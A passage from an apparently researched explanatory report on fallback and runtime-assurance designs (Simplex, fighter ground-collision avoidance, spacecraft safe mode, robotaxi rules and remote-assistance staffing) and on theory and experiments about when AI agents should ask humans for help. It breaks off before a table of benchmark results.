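A monitor's alarm helps only if the system has something safe to do next. A nuclear reactor's protection system can insert the control rods and end the chain reaction within seconds, which gives operators time to find out what went wrong. They still have to cool the fuel, which gives off heat at about 6% of full power just after shutdown. A car can also stop, though it may endanger other people if it stops in a traffic lane. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a backup that works immediately. Engineers call a machine that can stop safely fail-safe, and one that must keep working after a fault fail-operational.

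### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, a common fail-operational design, pairs a capable main controller that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a neural network, with a simple backup that they can verify. A decision module monitors both and switches control between them. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's complex main controller runs alongside a secondary controller, which uses control laws based on those of the older 747 to keep the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

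The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. An admissible state is recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from that point on. A car travelling at motorway speed 10 metres from a wall is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but no backup can prevent the crash. The switching module therefore has to act while the state is still recoverable. Because it checks only at intervals, it also needs a margin for what the main controller might do before the next check.

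Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at distance d and speed v, and its backup brakes at b = 4 metres per second squared, the European limit for an ordinary fallback stop. The clearance left after braking is

s = d − v²/(2b)

The state is recoverable as long as the clearance s is not negative. If the main controller accelerates at a, the clearance shrinks at a rate of v(1 + a/b), because the car gets closer and its stopping distance also grows. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) with a = 3, that rate is 35 metres per second. A module that checks ten times a second needs a margin of about 3.5 metres, so it must switch when the obstacle is about 53.5 metres away, although the car could stop in 50.

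*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes another way to make the check, by calculating what would happen if the main controller ran for one more interval and the backup then took over. With one check a second, the example car would have to switch to the backup at about 88 metres. A module that checks infrequently therefore makes the car brake for obstacles that the main controller might have handled smoothly.

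The guarantee also depends on the backup working as well as the engineers assumed. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car needs about 204 metres to stop. A module that assumed normal braking would switch to the backup 53.5 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 62 kilometres per hour, even though the module and the backup had both followed their specifications.

The module can return control to the main controller once the system has recovered. If it used the same threshold in both directions, control could flip back and forth, so engineers usually require a larger safety margin before returning control. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of the recoverable region as the main constraint on the switching logic. A cautious approximation of the region needs little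 computing to check but takes control from the main controller too often, while a more exact one needs more computing while the system runs.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. Before the main controller takes its next step, the backup proposes a recovery plan that would start after that step, and a module checks the plan. If the plan passes, the module stores it and lets the main controller act. Otherwise, the system follows the last plan that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. The researchers proved the design safe and applied it to groups of F-16 fighters, where it prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft move, because the module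 uses that model to check the plans.

None of these guarantees covers the whole system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original design protects only against faults in the main controller, and only if the backup and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. If all three share a computer, a crash of that computer would remove the protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors for the two sides, but it also lets them cooperate in perception. This could prevent unnecessary fallbacks, but each connection adds another way for one error to reach both sides.

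### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

A fighter pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground after blacking out in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which applies the Simplex idea with the pilot as the main controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the backup as a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

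The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to enter a safety buffer above the ground, the system takes control and performs this manoeuvre. It then returns control to the pilot, without having to work out why the pilot failed to act.

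Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. Rolling upright takes one second. The aircraft then pulls up along an arc with a radius of about 1,600 metres and loses about another 210 metres before it is level. The system therefore has to act at least 340 metres above the ground, 2.7 seconds before the aircraft would hit it. If the aircraft is upside down and needs two seconds to roll, the minimum height rises to about 460 metres.

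A fighter jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system waits to act until a pilot who intended to recover from a dive would almost certainly have started, and the pilot can override it. Acting earlier would be safer in a single dive, but fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system's task is also simpler than that of a robotaxi's monitor, because height above mapped terrain is the only measurement needed to detect the danger, and the same manoeuvre is right nearly every time. If the map is wrong, however, the system may act too late.

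### Spacecraft safe mode

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a spacecraft there cannot get advice in time to deal with a sudden fault. Its designers give it a safe mode, a state in which it can survive while it waits. The fault-protection software might trigger safe mode because the battery is low, the craft is pointing the wrong way or the main computer has restarted.

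The craft then abandons its planned observations and switches off equipment it does not need. It turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps its temperature within limits, and sends basic information to Earth through an antenna that does not need precise pointing. It normally stays in safe mode, sometimes for days, until engineers on the ground diagnose the fault and send commands to resume the mission.

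Safe mode suits unprecedented events because the response hardly depends on the cause. Whatever has gone wrong, the spacecraft needs power, a tolerable temperature and a radio link. It can wait for instructions because it is coasting through nearly empty space, and it usually loses only some observing time. But the descent to the surface of Mars takes about seven minutes, and a craft that stopped to await instructions would crash. For such dangerous phases, engineers suspend safe mode, the fail-safe response used for most of the mission, and make the craft fail-operational by programming it to switch to spare equipment and carry on.

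### What the rules require of a car that stops

The usual definitions for cars come from J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules the state adopted in April 2026, repeats two of them almost word for word. Fallback is the response to a failure that prevents reliable driving, or to leaving the operational domain. A human user may respond by driving or by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, while an automated system can only do the latter. The definition of that condition, like the European one, calls for a stable stop but does not say where the car should stop.

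The United Nations rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". A forum approved them in June, but the main regulation, number 185, is still open to objections from member countries. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), the regulation relies more on a company's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) and monitoring after release than on tests with fixed pass marks.

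Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the regulation's fallback rules set out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or exactly where it ends up. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, for example in the lane it was driving in, on the shoulder, on a road off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that a car leaving its operational domain must aim for a safe place and obey traffic rules, whether or not the design relies on a person who can take over.

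This flexibility is sensible, since the shoulder may be the best place to stop on one road and very dangerous on another. But it makes reports of bad stops more important. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of SAE's reading, the UN text does not require a company to report a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place. California's new reports of stuck cars leave out a robotaxi that blocks a lane for ten minutes while it waits for advice and then drives off by itself.

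### What the remote person decides

California distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving in real time. An assistant may give advice, set a new goal for the car, or tell it to fall back to a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staff requirements to fleets that have finished testing.

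| California's rules | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | No | Yes |
| Must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and hold it there | Yes | Yes |
| Driving licence | Valid licence | Valid for the past three years, with limits on violations and crashes |
| State permit in the person's own name | Not required | Required |
| Training and certification for each type of task | Required | Required |
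| Company must describe how it limits fatigue | Not required | Required |

A remote assistant might decide that a blocked street is passable or that the car should take another route, but the car still does all the driving. This protects against delays on the radio link, because nobody has to brake from a distance. But the design depends on the car being able to follow the advice safely in a scene it has just failed to interpret.

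A human assistant takes control more clearly when the order is to stop. The assistant must be able to halt the car in its current path and prevent it from doing anything in autonomous mode. They must also be able to let an emergency official move the car, or make it move as the official directs. During a police stop or inspection, the assistant may not move the car unless an officer says so.

The UN rules are vaguer about remote functions. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) points out that the draft refers to these functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, which disables automated driving until somebody lifts the order. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean that the car needs support with a tactical decision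 but continues to perform the entire driving task.

In October 2026 Britain proposed agreeing on four categories, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises as termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. It also suggested possible new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support does not arrive. This is a large gap to leave until a second version of the rules, because staff are most likely to be in short supply when many cars need help.

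### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of people busy answering requests is

people busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would need about 33 people to answer requests if each vehicle made one request per hour and each request took two minutes. If each vehicle made a request every five minutes, the fleet would need 400 people, or two for every five cars, and the company would have saved little by removing the drivers. Waymo's 70 staff on duty for 3,000 cars could answer at most 2,100 two-minute requests an hour, or one per car every 86 minutes.

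A company needs somewhat more staff than the average workload requires, because requests bunch together by chance. Telephone engineers have long used a formula by A. K. Erlang to work out how many more. It assumes that requests arrive independently and that their lengths vary randomly around the average. For the fleet that keeps 33 people busy, a team of 34 would leave cars waiting more than two and a half minutes on average. A team of 40 would cut the average wait to between three and four seconds. Six more people make such a difference because requests bunch only modestly in a large fleet, where some cars need more help than usual while others need less.

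An unfamiliar event removes this advantage. The cars run the same software, so if one cannot handle a situation, the others probably cannot either. Suppose a power cut darkens the traffic signals in one district, and 300 of the 1,000 cars request help at once. The other 700 still keep about 23 of the 40 staff busy, leaving 17 for the district. At two minutes per request, those 17 need about 36 minutes to answer all 300. If the situation is unfamiliar to the staff too and they take four minutes per request, the last car waits more than an hour.

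The problem gets worse if each answer settles only one junction. If each of the 300 cars needed help again every five minutes, the district alone would occupy 120 people and the queue would grow without end. The power cut might also weaken the mobile network that carries the requests, and the police and fire service would be calling the company at the same time. A staffing plan based on an ordinary month would not account for these problems.

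Engineers could apply one answer to every car in the district, such as an instruction on how to treat dark signals. This would shorten the queue, but a wrong answer would also reach every car. They could also raise the threshold for asking, but the cars would then make more mistakes without asking. Or they could have cars avoid the district until the power returns, but that would not help the cars already in it.

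California's rules require each company to describe how it decides how many remote assistants it needs. Its safety case must also cover response times and the average and longest delays on the communication link. The rules set no minimum number of assistants per car and no maximum wait when the car itself requests help. A regulator could test a company's staffing plan by asking how long the queue would become if a third of the fleet requested help within a minute.

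### Help that the system did not request

These calculations include only requests from cars that detect they are in difficulty. A car that assigns high confidence to a wrong assessment doesn't request help, so someone else has to initiate contact.

One of the design principles Marron and colleagues proposed in 2020 is passive acceptance of help. A passer-by should be able to warn a car of danger ahead, and a control centre should be able to override its decisions or stop it. If the machine is stuck without communications, it should still show people who owns it and, if possible, what state it is in. They suggest using a screen, a local data link or a printed sticker, which works even if the computer has failed.

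Since 1 July 2026, California has similarly required companies applying to test driverless cars to certify that they run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials, free to public agencies, whenever one of their cars is on a public road. Staff who know what the car is doing must answer within 30 seconds. An official beside the car must be able to reach them just as fast through a voice link in the vehicle.

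Officials can also declare an exclusion zone by sending the company an electronic message. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to the instruction, and cars stuck in traffic may take much longer to get out. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that a company that violates the rules may have its permit restricted or suspended.

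An exclusion zone works even when the cars cannot recognise the hazard, so a firefighter can keep them away from a flooded street even if their training data contained no floods. In principle, a similar warning could have kept the second robotaxi away from the towed pickup in Phoenix, but someone would have had to recognise the danger and contact the company within a few minutes, while the pickup was still moving.

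For help that the machine does request, Marron and colleagues list the decisions designers should make in advance. They should settle whether to contact a person or another machine, whether the helper should be nearby or in a control room, what skills the helper needs, and what information the system should send. Some of their other principles would reduce the need to ask:

- A factory vehicle that finds an unknown object in its path could nudge it to learn whether it is an empty box.
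- A robot could notice that it has tried the same action before without success.
- A taxi that cannot finish a trip could call another one for its passenger, because its designers gave it responsibility for the passenger as well as a destination.
- A car could copy the people around it. The researchers' example is a video from the 2011 tsunami in Japan, in which some drivers probably turned back only because those ahead of them had.

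The list came from discussions with scientists and professionals and a workshop for students, not from experiments, and some of the advice can backfire. Copying others works when they know something the car does not, but a robotaxi that joins a line of stationary vehicles because the next lane looks suspiciously empty may be joining other robotaxis that are waiting for remote assistance. Accepting warnings from strangers also gives pranksters and thieves a way to stop a car. California's emergency line and exclusion zones avoid much of that risk because only emergency officials can use them, but a passer-by who sees the danger first has to persuade an official to act.

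## Proofs about agents that ask for help

Engineers mostly use judgment to decide when a machine should ask a person for help. A few theorists have tried to prove that an agent, a program that chooses one action after another, can stay safe by asking in the right situations, and can ask less often as it learns.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose an agent has two buttons. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can find out which is which only by pressing one, when it is too late to change. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the Heaven or Hell problem. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar example with two worlds. In one, button A earns a point every round, while a single press of button B means earning nothing ever again.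 In the other, the buttons are swapped. Every strategy does badly in at least one world, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

Most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, for example because its surroundings reset after each attempt. This is true of a chess program, which can lose a million games while it learns, but not of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

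*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows what can happen without that assumption. It considers agents that eventually act as well as possible from wherever they have ended up, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never give up on an action for good, because one more try might bring maximum reward forever. If some course of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximum reward forever.

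A mentor who already knows which button is safe can solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares with hidden traps, using a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 6.7% of its moves and earned more reward than the mentor. It also earned more than three agents that explored by themselves until they fell into traps. But Mentee has no overall safety guarantee, because it can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

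### A model of catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a model in which an agent can have such a guarantee. The agent acts for T rounds. In each round it sees an input x describing its situation, and either chooses an action or queries a mentor. If it queries, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that.

Each action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, so small risks build up. An agent with a one-in-a-million risk per round has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million rounds.

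Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against the mentor by its regret:

regret = ∏ μ(xₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ μ(xₜ, agent's action)

If the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the agent with probability 95%, the regret is 0.04. The aim is for both the expected regret and the share of rounds with a query to approach zero as T grows. The agent knows T in advance, so it can be more careful when it has more rounds to survive.

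The agent never sees the payoffs. In reality, people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers, and it needs some reason to think that an answer in one situation applies in another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

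| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The right-hand side is a constant L times the distance between the inputs. Suppose the input is a road's grip on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is 0.1. If the mentor has shown what to do at a grip of 0.50, a car that does the same at 0.52 adds at most 0.002 to its risk.

### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm works in every case, even with local generalization. If the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor approaches zero, worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the mentor would certainly survive and the agent almost certainly would not.

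In the proof, each input is a random number between 0 and 1. Plaut and colleagues divide this range into equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe in each section. The penalty for the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises steadily towards the middle, as fast as local generalization allows. Because the penalty returns to zero at every edge, the safe action can switch from one section to the next, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

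Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. If there are 32,000 sections, at least 97% of them never get a question, and in those the agent can only guess. A wrong guess lowers its chance of surviving the round by about 8 in a million on average. The agent guesses wrong half the time, so the average reduction is about 4 in a million per round, and its chance of surviving all million rounds is about 2%. With a trillion rounds, a million questions and a billion sections, that chance is practically zero.

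The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million sections, the agent would guess just as badly, but each mistake would do so little harm that it would still have an 88% chance of surviving.

The agent's only difficulty in this proof is that the mentor's choices follow no pattern it could learn. None of the inputs is unusual, and the result holds even if the agent knows all of them and L in advance, so a detector for unusual inputs would not help.

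### An algorithm that asks when its examples are too far away

Plaut and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the mentor's policy, the rule that sets their action for each input, belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The class of rules "brake if the grip is below some value" has a VC dimension of 1, because any such rule that brakes at a grip of 0.6 also brakes at 0.4. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

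For a class with finite VC dimension, the inputs also must not be too concentrated in small regions. Plaut and colleagues have a version for inputs chosen by an adversary, but it requires a stricter limit on the class.

In each round, the algorithm does roughly the following:

1. It picks one of the candidate policies at random, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor, and notes the action this policy proposes.
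2. With a small probability, it queries the mentor anyway and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. It looks through the unfamiliar cases it has already asked about and finds the nearest one in which the mentor chose the proposed action.
4. If that case is further away than a set limit, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

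The comparison has to use cases with the same action. If a car is about to accelerate, a very similar scene in which the mentor braked gives no evidence that accelerating is safe.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much each one can cost. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for inputs described by n numbers the two give

regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1))

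share of rounds queried ≈ T^(−1/(4n+2))

When one number describes each situation, over a million rounds the agent asks for help in 10% of them and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, which gives a regret of 0.01. When ten numbers describe each situation, the agent makes only about two mistakes, but each can add 0.27. Covering a ten-dimensional space with examples takes so many questions that the algorithm has to treat distant cases as familiar.

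For a million rounds, the table gives these results and those from the newer analysis in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, where both quantities are about T^(−1/(2n+2)).

| Numbers describing each input | Regret, 2024 | Rounds queried, 2024 | Regret, newer analysis | Rounds queried, newer analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% | 0.18 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 | 53% |
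| 100 | 0.93 | 97% | 0.93 | 93% |

These figures help compare dimensions but do not predict any real agent's risk. The logarithm alone would multiply the regret by about 14, raising 0.01 to 0.14 and leaving no guarantee in ten dimensions.

An agent's regret falls very slowly with experience. By the 2024 formula, an agent whose inputs each consist of ten numbers needs 10²¹ rounds to bring its regret down to 0.1. At ChatGPT's rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, that many rounds would take about a billion years.

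A camera image consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and even the small language models that Wu and Hilton studied use 512 numbers to summarise their input. For inputs this large, an agent that asks for help nearly all the time and is still unsafe would be consistent with the theorem. However, real inputs may vary in far fewer ways than their raw size suggests, and the algorithm does not need to know the best description of them, as long as it can measure distances in some description that satisfies local generalization. The newer paper also suggests starting the agent with existing records, so that the mentor does not have to cover the whole input space. That would help most with common situations, because records contain few examples of rare ones.

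### High reward when mistakes are permanent

An agent can avoid every catastrophe and still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds where an action can permanently change which situations they face later.

Some earlier work compared an agent with the best policy from the agent's current state, so an agent that had entered Hell would count as performing perfectly. In the new paper, the agent and the mentor start from the same place, and each faces the consequences of its own choices.

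The proof divides the agent's lost reward into the part from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same state and the part from having reached worse states. Local generalization limits how far a copied action can change the chance of reaching each state. The researchers treat such a change as a catastrophe in the earlier model, and show that the total reward lost is at most T + 1 times that model's bound on the corresponding regret. The average loss per round therefore approaches zero, as does the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help.

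When each input is a single number and the agent runs for a million rounds, the average loss is about 3% of the maximum reward, again ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent would have the same average loss if it had a 3% chance of entering Hell at the start and otherwise matched a mentor in Heaven. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs too much computation and its guarantees become very weak in high dimensions.

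### Pessimistic agents

Bayesian agents decide when to ask for help without measuring distances. They start with a list of possible worlds, give each a probability and update the probabilities as they learn.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers the most probable worlds, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those worlds is best. It defers to a mentor if every plan might earn no reward, and sometimes when it estimates that the mentor would do much better than its own cautious plan.

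Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even one its designers never thought of. For any such event E, the agent's list includes a "doom" world that is identical to the real one until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until E happens, the agent's experience fits both worlds equally well, so the doom world never becomes less probable relative to the real one. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the doom world into account. Any plan that causes E immediately is then worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

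The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1−β) / (c·w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially assigned to the real world, and c is the doom world's initial probability divided by w. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.99999%.

This is the only result here that directly covers unprecedented events. However, designers cannot calculate c for an event they have not thought of, so they cannot tell whether their β is high enough unless they assume a limit on the event's complexity. The guarantee also stops applying to E once the mentor has caused it, because that refutes the doom world. Finally, the design discourages harmless new events as well as harmful ones.

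The pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. For example, when the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help approaches zero, but they cannot say how long this takes. They also assume that the real world and the mentor's policy are on the agent's lists. Lists long enough to make that plausible require far too much computing. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a newer paper by Ebtekar and Cohen that continues this work.

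Kosoy gets a definite rate by assuming much more. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and its advisor, and the world has a finite number of states. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and always has some minimum chance of taking the best one. The agent takes an action on its own only if every hypothesis it still considers gives the advisor some chance of taking that action, and otherwise it delegates. In the example with two worlds, a single delegation is enough, because the advisor would press A in only one of them.

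If the agent plans about a million rounds ahead, Kosoy's formulas give a regret of about 3% of the maximum reward and about 32 delegations, ignoring the factors that depend on the hypotheses. But with 100 hypotheses, those factors multiply the regret bound by at least 1,000, which makes it larger than the maximum reward, so it guarantees nothing. Kosoy's stronger assumptions let the agent approach the best possible reward even if its advisor rarely takes the best action.

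### Mentors in practice

Plaut and colleagues measure regret relative to the mentor, so their agent is only as safe as the mentor it copies. They assume the mentor is almost always safe, and suggest that applications without such a mentor may be better avoided. This standard is very demanding over many rounds. A mentor whose policy fails once in 100,000 rounds has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million rounds without a failure. For a 99% chance, it could fail only about once in 100 million rounds, and by the rule of three, supporting a claim of that failure rate would take 300 million rounds without a failure.

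The mentor in these models chooses the action, whereas in practice a remote operator may only confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a dangerous plan even if they would never carry it out themselves, so approval is weaker evidence of safety than a demonstration.

These models assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. During a power cut that confuses hundreds of robotaxis at once, an answer could take more than half an hour. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. The agent can either abstain, which always earns zero, or commit to a policy it already has. That policy works well in familiar situations, but far from them its losses can be arbitrarily large.

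One proof shows that an agent that commits in its first round, however unfamiliar the input, can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose one input in ten is more than 10 units from familiar conditions, one in 100 is more than 100 units away, and so on, and the loss grows in proportion to the distance. Inputs 10 to 100 units away then add about as much to the expected loss as inputs 100 to 1,000 units away, and so on without end, so the total is infinite. Caution doesn't help if every input is very unfamiliar, because committing could be ruinous and abstaining could give up a reward in every round, as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

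The cautious algorithm works between these extremes. It commits only within a trusted region around familiar conditions, and stops committing wherever results show that it is harmful. If inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution, the algorithm's average regret approaches zero, though again very slowly in high dimensions. It works only if abstaining is safe, so it suits fail-safe machines but not fail-operational ones.

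### Policies and distances in practice

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues must be given a class of policies that contains the mentor's. If the class omits that policy, the guarantee does not apply, and nobody has written down a simple class that contains a good driver's policy. A larger class is less likely to omit it, but it increases the regret bound in proportion to its VC dimension and requires much more computing. When each input is a single number, a million rounds and a VC dimension of only 10 might require the algorithm to keep weights for about 10⁵⁶ policies.

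The distance measure may be the hardest part to get right. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* gives the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a suitable measure would have to treat the two spots as far apart. The researchers compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which no one has built. They can't drop local generalization, because Plaut and colleagues proved that without it an agent that seldom asks for help cannot reliably avoid catastrophe, even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn.

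A measure based on appearance could fail in Koopman's example of two people with stop signs. If the mentor has shown the car how to handle only the pedestrian, the car may treat the construction worker as a familiar case and drive on without asking.

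## Experiments on when agents ask and how people take over

Experiments have tested how often real agents fail to ask when they should and how well the people they ask respond, usually separately. The proofs do not show either. To judge whether an agent asked at the right moments, researchers need a rule for when asking is worthwhile.

### The cost rule

Suppose an agent has chosen an action and estimates that it is right with probability p. Asking a person costs c_ask, mostly in the person's time. A wrong action costs c_error, and a right one costs nothing. Acting alone then costs (1−p)·c_error on average, so asking is cheaper when c_ask is less than that, or

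p < 1 − c_ask / c_error

If an error is four times as bad as asking a question, the confidence threshold for acting alone is 75%. An agent that is 70% sure should ask, because the expected harm of acting alone is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 times the harm of asking.

An agent that overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points will ask only when its true chance is below 65%. The rule is harder to apply when errors are more serious. If an error is a million times as bad as asking a question, the agent should act alone only when its chance of being wrong is below one in a million. By the rule of three, supporting that estimate would take three million similar cases without an error.

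The rule also assumes that the helper is always right. If the helper is right with probability q, the expected cost of asking is c_ask + (1−q)·c_error, and the threshold falls to q − c_ask/c_error. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this version for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one. With a helper who is right 90% of the time and the same costs as before, the agent should ask only when it is less than 65% sure.

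### Eight models with different thresholds

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured the escalation thresholds that language models use when nobody gives them one. They tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled, a lender approved a loan or readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

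For most cases, the model also received an accuracy signal, a sentence stating how often a simple statistical rule was right about cases of that kind. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to find the level at which a model asked for help half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it asked half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
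| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

The figures come from a straight line fitted to each model's results. A figure over 100% means the line predicts that the model would ask more than half the time even if the signal were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had no information about the costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a system that asks much less often. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold.

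The researchers then removed the signal and used each model's rate of asking to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were 38 percentage points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some of the comments. The method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's confidence. If a model also asks more because it has less information, the inferred estimate will be too low.

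DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a question, and counted how often the models' choices matched the rule implied by those penalties.

| What the model had, besides the accuracy signal | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62% | 65% |
| The cost ratio | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning before the decision | 62% | 73% |
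| Both | 79% | 87% |

More reasoning alone did not help Qwen. Its predictions improved, but it asked less often and so acted in too many cases where it should have asked.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and compared the result with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including film choices, which were not in its training.

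DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that this near-perfect result depended on the accuracy signal. Without it, the model chose correctly about 84% of the time over a range of cost ratios, and between 48% and 68% of the time at a ratio of one to four, where the right choice depends most on the exact accuracy. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, typically 75% to 85%. The experiment shows that a model can learn to apply the cost rule, but it does not test unfamiliar situations, in which nobody can tell the model how accurate it is likely to be.

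### Gaps that appear during a task

An agent working on a long task also has to notice that something is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, contradicted or made vague three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could find most of the gaps only after starting work, and could not realistically guess the answers. They could ask a simulated colleague, which gave the missing detail if the question was about one of the gaps.

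The table shows how often four models from early 2026 completed a task in at least one of three attempts.

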